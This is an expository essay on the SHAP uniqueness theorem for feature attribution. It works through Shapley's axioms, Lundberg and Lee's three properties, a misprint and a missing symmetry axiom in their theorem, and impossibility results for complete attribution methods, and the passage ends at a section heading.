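# Local accuracy, missingness and consistency in the SHAP uniqueness theorem

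## Dividing one prediction among its features

The SHAP uniqueness theorem is about explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. A model takes an input with several features, such as a patient's symptoms or the words of an email, and returns a number. Someone who has to act on that number may want to know how much each feature contributed to it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) stated that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties, which they named local accuracy, missingness and consistency. That way is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. Lundberg and Lee named their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for tabular data.

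### What an attribution is for

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. It is local because it concerns a single input, so a high temperature may account for most of one patient's risk score and none of another's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as distributing credit or blame for the prediction and distinguish it from the causal question of what would happen if somebody intervened on the feature. A model that predicts illness from purchases of cough syrup may give those purchases a large attribution, even though they do not cause the illness.

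The division is easy when the model's output is a weighted sum of its features, $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Moving feature $i$ from its average value to its value in $x$ changes the output by $w_i$ times the difference, regardless of the other features' values, so that change is the obvious amount to attribute to feature $i$.

Dividing a prediction becomes difficult when the effect of one feature depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee used a small example, a sickness score, in a study that asked people to divide the credit themselves. The score is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. Fever therefore raises the score by 5 if the patient has no cough, but lowers it by 3 if the patient has one. For a patient with both symptoms, the score of 2 could be divided into 5 for fever and −3 for cough, but −3 and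 5, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0 also add up to 2.

A modeller can check a prediction against what later happened to the patient, but no observation shows how much of the score came from the fever. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write that researchers turned to axioms because attributions are hard to evaluate empirically. In this approach, researchers state the properties that any attribution ought to have and ask which methods have them. A uniqueness theorem is the best result this approach can produce, since anyone who accepts the properties must accept the same method.

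This matters in practice because the available methods disagree a good deal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still uses the uniqueness argument, introducing Shapley attributions as the only additive ones with Lundberg and Lee's three properties.

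### Cooperative games and marginal contributions

The theorem comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain and ignores how individual players move. In the version used here, a game consists of a finite set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives every set $S$ of players a number $v(S)$, its worth, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. A game is thus a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each set. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) states the question that the theory tries to answer: given what each group could get, what payoff should go to each player? A model's features can be treated as players even though they have no strategies and do not bargain, because the theory already leaves out both.

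Player $i$'s marginal contribution to a set $S$ of other players is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in worth when the player joins. Each player has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, one for each set of other players, and they can differ widely. In the sickness score, the fever has two, 5 and −3.

Paying people what they add is an old principle in economics. Hart (1990) points out in *Advances in Value Theory* that it cannot be applied directly, because if every player receives its marginal contribution to the group of all the others, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the payments do not generally add up to $v(N)$. In the sickness score, each symptom would receive −3, for a total of −6, when the amount to divide is 2. Giving each symptom the value it has alone also fails, since those values total 10.

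### Turning a model and an input into a game

Treating features as players requires knowing what the model would output if only some of the features were present. Most models accept only complete inputs, so this output has to be defined.

Lundberg and Lee do this with a simplified input and a mapping. The simplified input $x'$ is a vector of ones and zeros that records which features are present in $x$, the input to be explained. The mapping $h_x$ turns any such vector $z'$ into a full model input, with the original value from $x$ wherever $z'$ has a one and a filler value wherever it has a zero. For text the filler can be a word count of zero, and for an image it can be the average of the neighbouring pixels. Applied to $x'$, the mapping returns the original input, $h_x(x') = x$.

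Running the model on the filled-in input gives the value function $f_x(z') = f(h_x(z'))$. Write $f_x(S)$ for its value when exactly the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$v(S) = f_x(S) - f_x(\varnothing)$$

is a cooperative game with the features as players. The subtraction is there only to make the empty set worth zero. The baseline $f_x(\varnothing)$, the output with every feature absent, cancels out of every marginal contribution. For the sickness score, "absent" can simply mean that the patient does not have the symptom. The baseline is then 0 and the game is

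$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{\text{fever}\}) = v(\{\text{cough}\}) = 5, \quad v(\{\text{fever}, \text{cough}\}) = 2.$$

The choice of filler can change the game completely. Sarpong and Commey list three common options: put in one fixed reference value, average the output over values drawn from some reference distribution, or average it over the values that the absent features tend to take given the ones that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the last of these, a conditional expectation, and then approximate it with simpler fillers. (With an average there is strictly no single filled-in input for $h_x$ to return, and one defines $f_x$ directly as the average output.)

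A model with a redundant feature shows how the treatment of absent features can change the game. Suppose $f(x) = x_1$, the second feature is an exact copy of the first in all the data, both average zero, and the input is $(1, 1)$. If absent features take their average value, adding the second feature never changes the output, so its marginal contributions are both 0. If one instead conditions on the features that are present, then seeing $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, and the second feature alone is worth as much as the first alone. The uniqueness theorem takes the game as given, so it doesn't determine which treatment to use.

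### The Shapley value

Let the players join one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in worth at the moment it joins. These credits always add up to $v(N)$, because each step begins at the level where the previous one stopped. They depend on the order, though. With fever first, fever gets 5 and cough gets −3; with cough first, the numbers change places. The Shapley value averages over all $n!$ orders:

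$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players before $i$ in $\pi$. In the sickness score there are two orders, and each symptom gets $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random".

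Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$, so one can collect them. Suppose that set is $S$. Its members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the $n - |S| - 1$ players who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by $n!$ gives the share of orders in which exactly $S$ precedes $i$, and the formula becomes a weighted sum over sets:

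$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

Serrano writes the weight as $(|S| - 1)!\,(n - |S|)!/n!$. His sum runs over the sets that include $i$, so each $S$ has one more member, but the result is the same.

With two players both weights are one half, so the sickness score hides the fact that the weights are generally unequal. An example from Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, has three features. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever, and a positive nasal swab. Knowing nothing, the analyst says 0.10; knowing all three facts, 0.98. The (invented) estimates for partial information give the fever these marginal contributions:

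| Facts known before the fever | Orders, out of 6 | Estimate without fever | Estimate with fever | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| no cough | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| positive swab | 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| no cough, positive swab | 2 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is $0.43/6$, or about 0.072. The same calculation gives about 0.842 for the swab and about −0.033 for the missing cough. Up to rounding, the three values add up to 0.88, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the final estimate of 0.98. A fever raises the estimate much less once the swab has come back positive, because the estimate is already close to 1.

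For the redundant feature above, the Shapley value is $(1, 0)$ if absent features take their average and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ under conditioning.

### Shapley's axioms

Shapley started with conditions on a rule that assigns payoffs $\phi(v)$ to every game $v$, and proved that only averaging over orders satisfies them. Today they are usually stated as four conditions.

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the full set of players, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
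- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, and Maschler, Solan and Zamir define it this way in *The Shapley value*, part of their textbook. Shapley's own list was shorter. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the 1953 efficiency axiom applied to any set $T$ such that players outside $T$ never affect the worth of any coalition, and it required the members of $T$ to share $v(T)$ among themselves. Every null player falls outside some such $T$, so this axiom covered both efficiency and the null player condition.

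In the sickness score example, the axioms determine the answer without any mention of orders. The game is the sum of three simpler ones. The first assigns 5 to any set that contains fever, the second assigns 5 to any set that contains cough, and the third assigns −8 to the full pair and 0 to every other set. (For the pair, $5 + 5 - 8 = 2$.) In the first game, cough is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency fever gets 5. In the second, cough gets 5 and fever gets 0 for the same reasons. In the third, the two symptoms are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each −4. By additivity, fever receives $5 + 0 - 4 = 1$, and so does cough.

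Symmetry and efficiency are enough to give fever and cough 1 each in this game, because the two features are interchangeable from the start. The same can happen in larger games. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which a bill needs 51 votes and the parties hold 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1. A set of parties is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 otherwise. The one-seat parties never turn a losing group into a winning one, so they get nothing. Any two of the other three can pass the bill, so the party with 5 seats is interchangeable with the two that have 46, and each of the three gets a third.

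Most games have no such regularities, and for those the result depends mainly on additivity. Additivity is also the axiom least clearly about fairness. Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience that keeps the solution simple to compute. Hart is somewhat more favorable, arguing that if chance will decide between two equally likely games, it seems natural that the value beforehand should be the average of the two games' values. For models, the corresponding case would be an ensemble that averages the outputs of two models. Additivity makes the attributions average too, as long as both models use the same filler. That is convenient, but it is hard to see why someone asking about a single prediction should insist on it. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that additivity and the null-player axiom can both be replaced by the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that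 player's own marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee built their theorem on his version.

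## The theorem as Lundberg and Lee stated it

Young's theorem is about games, and Lundberg and Lee wanted a result about explanations. They start by noting that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model in its place, which they call the explanation model and write as $g$. The original model is $f$ and the input to be explained is $x$. The explanation model takes binary vectors $z'$ of length $M$, where $M$ is the number of simplified features.

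### Definition 1

An additive feature attribution method, in Definition 1, is one whose explanation model is linear in these binary variables:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i, \qquad z' \in \{0,1\}^M, \quad \phi_i \in \mathbb{R}$$

The explanation is therefore a starting number $\phi_0$ plus a fixed amount for each feature that is present, regardless of which other features are present. For the patient with fever and cough, the Shapley values give $g(z') = z'_{\text{fever}} + z'_{\text{cough}}$, with $\phi_0 = 0$. This matches the model's score of 2 when both symptoms are present. With fever alone it gives 1, but the model's score is 5. Lundberg and Lee write that local methods are meant to keep $g(z')$ close to $f(h_x(z'))$ for $z'$ near $x'$, but this aim is not part of the definition. The definition restricts only the form of $g$, so it excludes very little.

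Lundberg and Lee place six existing methods in the class of additive feature attribution methods. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of $f$ around $x$. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence already used Shapley's formula.

### Properties 1 to 3

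Property 1 is local accuracy:

$$\phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i = g(x') = f(x)$$

At the input being explained, the explanation model has to return exactly what the original model returns. In the sickness score the baseline is 0, so the amounts for fever and cough must add up to 2. The published version adds that $\phi_0 = f(h_x(0))$, the output with every feature absent; an earlier version of Lundberg and Lee's paper lacks that clause. (The earlier version also uses $h_x$ for the map in the opposite direction, from $x$ to $x'$, and writes $h_x^{-1}$ where the published one has $h_x$.)

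Property 2 is missingness:

$$x'_i = 0 \implies \phi_i = 0$$

A feature that is absent from the input gets no credit. If a spam filter looks for the word "refund" and an email doesn't contain it, the word's attribution for that email is zero, even if adding the word would change the output substantially. Local accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, because its sum contains the product $\phi_i x'_i$, which is zero for any value of $\phi_i$ when $x'_i$ is zero.

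Property 3 is consistency. Let $z' \setminus i$ be the vector $z'$ with its $i$-th entry set to zero, and write $\Delta_i f_x(z')$ as shorthand for $f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)$, the difference that feature $i$ makes. The property then requires, of every pair of models $f$ and $f'$, that

$$\Delta_i f'_x(z') \ge \Delta_i f_x(z') \ \text{ for every } z' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$$

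Each side of the first inequality is a marginal contribution of feature $i$, or zero if $z'$ does not include $i$. Suppose someone revises the sickness score so that a patient with both symptoms gets 4 instead of 2. Fever's marginal contributions change from 5 and −3 to 5 and −1. Neither has fallen, so fever's attribution must not fall. Its Shapley value satisfies this requirement, rising from 1 to 2.

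One can check local accuracy and missingness from a single explanation of a single model, but consistency compares the explanations of two models. It therefore applies only to an attribution rule, a procedure that gives an attribution for every model.

### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Lundberg and Lee state that only one possible explanation model follows Definition 1 and satisfies Properties 1, 2 and 3. They give its coefficients in their formula (8):

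$$\phi_i(f, x) = \sum_{z' \subseteq x'} \frac{|z'|!\,(M - |z'| - 1)!}{M!} \bigl[ f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i) \bigr]$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of ones in $z'$, and $z' \subseteq x'$ means that $z'$ has ones only where $x'$ has them. The formula contains a misprint, but it is clear from the surrounding text that the attributions must be the Shapley values of the game that $f$, $x$ and $h_x$ define.

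The theorem refers to one explanation model, but the uniqueness must belong to the rule that assigns attributions across models. For the sickness score taken alone, attributions of 5 and −3 satisfy local accuracy and missingness just as 1 and 1 do, and there is no second model for consistency to compare it with. Lundberg and Lee also say that the uniqueness holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which leaves open how to fill in absent features.

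The main text contains no proof. Lundberg and Lee appeal to Young's 1985 result, which they describe as resting on three axioms, two of which resemble Properties 1 and 3. They call the third, which they don't name, "redundant in this setting" and argue for this in their supplement. They add that Property 2 is needed to adapt the game-theoretic proofs to additive methods. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, objects that the theorem is not at all trivial and that the original material has no full proof. He gives a full proof of a corrected version of the theorem.

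### How symmetry left the list

The unnamed axiom is symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had included a year earlier in a short workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). There they list what they call three basic assumptions from game theory: efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. They correctly credit Young with showing that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Their symmetry condition is the usual one, with $f_x$ in place of $v$.

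| Young's axiom for games | Workshop paper, 2016 | Conference paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| efficiency | efficiency | local accuracy |
| strong monotonicity | monotonicity | consistency |
| symmetry | symmetry | not listed |
| none exactly | not listed | missingness |

The first two rows mostly involve a change of name, with a baseline added because a model's output may not be zero when no features are present. Van Batenburg proves both matches, taking the present features as the players. He needs missingness for the first match because absent features could otherwise receive some of the credit. For the second, he also limits the consistency condition to sets of present features.

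Lundberg and Lee explained the monotonicity condition more accurately in 2017 than in 2016. In 2016 they wrote that a feature which increases $f$ more than $f'$ in all situations should have a larger effect for $f$, although their formula required only an effect at least as large. Their 2017 explanation, that the attribution "should not decrease", matches the formula.

Missingness has no exact counterpart in game theory because every player in a game is present. The similar null-player axiom concerns a player who joins and adds nothing, whereas missingness concerns a feature that was absent from the input. Lundberg and Lee probably came to need missingness because they changed the sum in local accuracy. In the workshop paper, $f(x)$ equals the sum of all the $\phi_i$, whether or not the features are present. In the conference paper, each $\phi_i$ is multiplied by $x'_i$, so the attributions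 of absent features drop out of the condition.

Dropping symmetry was a bolder step, and the theorem fails without that assumption. Van Batenburg constructs a rule that has all three of the 2017 properties and differs from the Shapley value, so Young's symmetry assumption is needed for models too.

### The misprint in formula (8)

The weight in formula (8) belongs to a different form of the sum. In the standard formula, it multiplies the difference between $S$ with $i$ added and $S$ alone, where $S$ holds only the features that arrive before $i$. Lundberg and Lee print that version correctly one page earlier, for Shapley regression values. In formula (8), however, they take the difference between $z'$ and $z'$ with $i$ removed. Because $z'$ already includes $i$, the weight wrongly counts $i$ among the features that arrive before it.

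The result is undefined whenever every feature is present, which is the usual situation with tabular data. The sum then includes the term $z' = x'$, where $|z'| = M$ and the weight contains $(-1)!$. In the sickness score this happens to the term that should bring in fever's contribution of −3. (Skipping all the vectors that include $i$ would not help, because for the others the difference is zero.)

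Shifting the count by one repairs this, but there is a further problem when some features are absent. Van Batenburg gives an example with three features, of which the third is absent, so that $M = 3$ and $x' = (1, 1, 0)$. The model's output is 0 with no features present, 2 when exactly the first two are present, and 1 for every other set. The attributions should add up to 2. The first feature contributes 1 whether it arrives before or after the second, which means that its attribution is simply the sum of the weights:

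| Features present in $z'$ | Contribution of feature 1 | Weight as printed | Weight shifted, $M = 3$ | Weight shifted, counting only the 2 present features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second feature gets the same as the first, and the third gets zero. With the printed weights the total is therefore 1 instead of 2, so the formula breaks the authors' own Property 1. The total is still 1 after the shift, because $M$ counts the absent feature while the sum leaves out every set that contains it. Half of the weight is missing. Van Batenburg's corrected formula makes both changes. In Lundberg and Lee's notation it is

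$$\phi_i(f, x) = \sum_{\substack{z' \subseteq x' \\ z'_i = 1}} \frac{(|z'| - 1)!\,(|x'| - |z'|)!}{|x'|!} \bigl[ f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i) \bigr]$$

where $|x'|$ is the number of features present in $x$. For an absent feature the sum has no terms, so its attribution is zero, as Property 2 demands.

Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, calls the discrepancy a small typo and reports that Lundberg and Lee note it in an errata document. He assumes that every feature is present, so $|x'| = M$ and only the count needs shifting. Lee (2022), in lecture slides, pairs the usual weight with its matching difference, $v(S \cup i) - v(S)$. Nobody disputes which numbers Lundberg and Lee meant, so the misprint does little harm beyond puzzling readers who try to compute from the formula.

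None of the three reviewers of Lundberg and Lee's conference submission mentioned the problem with formula (8) or the missing symmetry axiom. One had read the supplement closely enough to find a faulty algorithm and an incomplete proof of another theorem, on computing Shapley values by regression. Another praised the paper's "detailed proofs".

### What the authors infer from it

If only one rule has the three properties, every other rule lacks at least one of them. Lundberg and Lee hold that all six methods in their class satisfy missingness. They infer from this that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

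Lundberg and Lee then apply the inference to particular methods. LIME's users choose a loss function, a weighting of the sampled points and a penalty on complexity. The usual choices, which Lundberg and Lee call heuristic, do not yield Shapley values. They conclude that LIME violates local accuracy or consistency, but their argument does not show which. DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at a reference input, so it already has local accuracy, and consistency is the only property it can violate. They therefore build a modified version, Deep SHAP, from Shapley values for the network's components. They say that SHAP is the only additive measure that has Properties 1 to 3 and defines absent features by conditional expectation.

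Lundberg and Lee had been milder about the rival methods in their workshop paper. They described LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as approximations to Shapley values that make some arbitrary choices, and wrote that breaking an axiom "would lead to potentially confusing behavior". In 2017 they wrote that the same methods violated properties they called desirable.

These deductions rely on the theorem, so they don't need a pair of models on which DeepLIFT's attribution to a feature falls even though the feature's contribution does not. This keeps the argument short but makes it depend on the theorem being correct. Once symmetry is restored as a premise, a method that differs from the Shapley value could have all three properties and lack only symmetry, so showing that a method is inconsistent would require examining the method itself.

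Researchers still repeat the 2017 version. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, use Shapley values to measure how much six vision language models rely on video frames and how much on text when they answer multiple-choice questions. They first list four properties, including symmetry, that single out the Shapley value among payment rules for games. For explaining models, they give local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and cite Lundberg and Lee for the claim that the attribution with these properties is the Shapley value. Leaving out symmetry does not affect their measurements, because they estimate Shapley values in any case, but the three properties would also permit other attributions of the same answers.

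## Local accuracy and efficiency

Of the three properties, local accuracy is the closest to its game-theoretic counterpart, efficiency. If the constant $\phi_0$ equals the model's output with every feature absent, then attributions are locally accurate exactly when they are efficient for the game built from the model.

### The translation

Let $A$ be the set of features present in $x$, those with $x'_i = 1$. The translation takes four lines:

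$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i &= f(x) \\
\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in A} \phi_i &= f(x) \\
\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in A} \phi_i &= f_x(A) \\
\sum_{i \in A} \phi_i &= f_x(A) - f_x(\varnothing) = v(A)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is local accuracy. The second drops the absent features, whose terms are zero because $x'_i$ is zero. The third uses $h_x(x') = x$, which makes the model's output at $x$ the value of the set $A$. The fourth substitutes $\phi_0 = f_x(\varnothing)$ and moves it to the other side, which gives efficiency for the game $v$ with the features in $A$ as players. Each step is reversible, so efficiency also implies local accuracy.

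These lines concern one model and one input. Turning a whole attribution rule for models into a payoff rule for games also requires the attributions to depend on the model only through its game, which van Batenburg derives from consistency. It further requires every game to come from some model. Given a game $v$, he defines a model that outputs $v(S)$ on the input where exactly the features in $S$ are present, and 0 on all other inputs. This works only if different sets produce different inputs. It fails for a patient whose temperature equals the filler value, because adding the temperature then leaves the input unchanged, so its contribution is zero for every model.

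The same requirement has other names in the literature on neural networks. DeepLIFT's version is called summation-to-delta. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call theirs completeness. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as the first of Shapley's axioms.

### Why the constant has to be fixed

Only the fourth line uses the value of $\phi_0$, but the theorem fails if $\phi_0$ may be any number. A counterexample is the rule that gives every feature 0 and sets $\phi_0 = f(x)$. This rule is locally accurate, since $f(x) + 0 = f(x)$. It satisfies missingness because absent features get 0, and consistency because an attribution that is always 0 never falls. It also satisfies symmetry, because all features get the same amount. For the patient with fever and cough, the rule sets $\phi_0 = 2$ and gives both symptoms 0.

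If $\phi_0$ can take any value, local accuracy doesn't constrain the values assigned to the features, because $\phi_0$ can always be chosen to make up the difference. Twice the Shapley values would also satisfy it, with 2 for fever, 2 for cough and $\phi_0 = -2$.

Lundberg and Lee fix $\phi_0$ under Property 1 only in the published version of their paper. In the earlier version, they give $\phi_0 = f_x(\varnothing)$ as a general condition only after Theorem 2, in a remark about computing Shapley values by regression. Read literally, the earlier Theorem 1 is therefore false even with symmetry added. They surely meant $\phi_0$ to be this baseline, since they use it in both versions to describe DeepLIFT and Shapley regression values.

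Both versions also contain a slip about the constant. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attributions $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $E[x_j]$ is the feature's average, and the constant $\phi_0 = b$. These add up to $f(x)$ only if $\sum_j w_j E[x_j]$ is zero. For example, if $f(x) = 2x + 1$, the average is 3 and the input is 5, then the output is 11 and the attribution is 4. The constant must therefore be 7, which is the output at the average input, but $b$ is 1.

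Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring the attributions to add up to $f(x)$ itself, without a baseline, leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model always outputs 7, no feature affects the output, so each should get 0, yet the attributions would have to add up to 7. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more intuitive reason for using a baseline, which is that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition, so that the attributions still nearly add up to $f(x)$.

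### How little the sum says about fit

Local accuracy requires the explanation model to match the original model at only one point, $x'$, although Lundberg and Lee present the explanation model as an approximation of the original. Fixing $\phi_0$ makes the two models match at a second point, where every feature is absent. With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, and the explanation may be very inaccurate on the other 1,022.

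The sickness score shows this with two features. The table compares the Shapley explanation with the additive function that has the smallest total squared error over all four combinations.

| Symptoms present | Model | Shapley explanation | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| fever | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| cough | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley explanation is exact in the first and last rows and off by 4 in the middle two, for a total squared error of 32. The best additive fit is off by 2 in every row, for a total of 16. Both give fever and cough 1 each and differ only in the constant. The best fit is the better approximation overall, but it violates local accuracy because it gets the patient's own score wrong. No additive function could match all four rows, because each symptom adds 5 on its own and the function would have to give 10 for both together.

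A locally accurate explanation can also fit the model much worse. Attributions of 5 for fever and −3 for cough add up to the score of 2, but they give −3 for a patient with only a cough, for whom the model outputs 5.

### Should attributions add up?

The main argument for requiring the attributions to sum to the gap between the baseline and the prediction is that if they fall short, part of the gap is unexplained, and a reader of the list can't tell how large that part is. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a "sanity check" that the accounting is comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit data, rather than only to pick the top label.

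A complete account also prevents a failure of plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution gives the variable nothing, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Completeness requires an attribution of 1. (With several variables, the same conclusion also needs the variables that did not change to get zero.)

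Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and argue that efficiency is the one axiom that matters for explaining models, because it connects the attributions to the quantity under study. They regard the choice among efficient rules as secondary, but these rules can give very different attributions. If a rule credits each feature with its marginal contribution and gives the order "fever first" a weight $p$ between 0 and 1, fever gets $8p - 3$ and cough gets $5 - 8p$. The total is always 2, but fever's share ranges from −3 to 5 depending on $p$.

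Checking the sum also cannot detect a bad choice of game. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where the two features are jointly normal with mean zero, unit variance and correlation $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and the input $(2, 0)$, the output is 2 and the average output is 0.5. Their formulas give 3.25 and −1.75 when absent features are filled in by conditioning on the present ones. These add up to 1.5, the output minus the average. Another treatment of the correlation, which they prefer, gives 2 and 0, which add up to the output itself. Both pairs pass a check of the arithmetic, though the first assigns a large negative amount to a feature whose value is zero.

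Other researchers doubt that attributions need to add up at all. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, point out that many users only want to rank features, and multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions to sets of 0 other features, 1 other feature, and so on, then gives these averages equal weight, which Kwon and Zou attribute to efficiency. If contributions to small sets are more informative than contributions to large ones, equal weights make the ranking less accurate.

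To test this, they add features in order of attribution size and measure how quickly the model's expected output, given the features added so far, approaches the actual prediction. Even for linear models with two correlated features, they find that the Shapley value ranks the less useful feature first for some inputs, and that these inputs become more common as the correlation rises. Their alternative gives up efficiency and learns the weights from data. On several real data sets, the features it ranks highest recover the predictions better. This is a good reason to give up efficiency when the aim is to choose a few features that nearly reproduce a prediction, but a weaker one when the attributions must account for the whole prediction, as when an insurer has to explain a full premium.

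Taimeskhanov and Garreau object instead that completeness leaves too little freedom. If a feature with no influence on the model must also get zero, then in a model that depends on a single feature $j$, that feature must get exactly $f(x_j) - f(b_j)$, where $b_j$ is its baseline value. If attributions must also be linear in the model, they are fixed for every model that is a sum of one-feature functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness and the zero condition "overly restrictive" and keep only linearity. Their objection is compatible with Il Idrissi and colleagues' wide choice of efficient rules, because that choice concerns how to divide interactions between features, and sums of one-feature functions have no interactions.

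### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used this rigidity to make the most serious case against complete methods. They studied whether attributions let a user infer how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher temperature would raise a patient's score or whether the model responds to temperature at all. They proved that for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients, such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

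A model with one feature is enough to see why. Suppose the score depends only on temperature, the patient has 39 degrees, and the reference patients all have 37. Completeness fixes the attribution as the score at 39 minus the score at 37. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Score at 37 | Score at 39 | Effect of a slight rise from 39 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | score rises | 3 |
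| B | 2 | 5 | score falls | 3 |
| C | 8 | 5 | score rises | −3 |
| D | 8 | 5 | score falls | −3 |

A user who sees an attribution of 3 cannot tell A from B, and one who sees −3 cannot tell C from D. The construction extends to many features by linearity. If we add up one such function for each feature, any pattern of local behavior can occur with any list of attributions.

The construction needs reference data away from the input and a model class rich enough to contain functions that behave differently near the input and farther away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about local behavior. The test has one success rate when the score would rise and another when it would not, each for the least favorable model, and the two rates add up to at most 1. Always answering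 "it rises", without using the attributions, already reaches that maximum, with rates of 1 and 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with networks trained on tabular and image data. These address the objection that the theorems describe worst cases and that nobody trains a network to fool an attribution method. Tests that used the attributions to detect whether a behavior was present performed close to chance, judged by their rates of detection and false alarms. The theorems are therefore hard to dismiss as relevant only to contrived functions. On the image data, however, methods without completeness also did no better than chance, so dropping completeness would not have solved the problem there.

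The theorems do not apply to linear models, where a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, so the sign does reveal the direction of the effect. They cover the common approximation of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, but not the conditional version that Lundberg and Lee use as their definition.

I think most users of SHAP would say its best defense is that it answers a different question. In the table, 3 is the right amount for both A and B if you want to know how much of the difference from the reference patients comes from temperature. It misleads only when somebody reads it as advice about lowering the fever. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on nearby inputs and looking at the outputs directly.

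## Consistency and strong monotonicity

Local accuracy fixes the total credit for one prediction but not how it is divided among the features. Consistency limits how a feature's share can change when the model changes. It is Young's strong monotonicity axiom in machine learning notation.

### One condition in two notations

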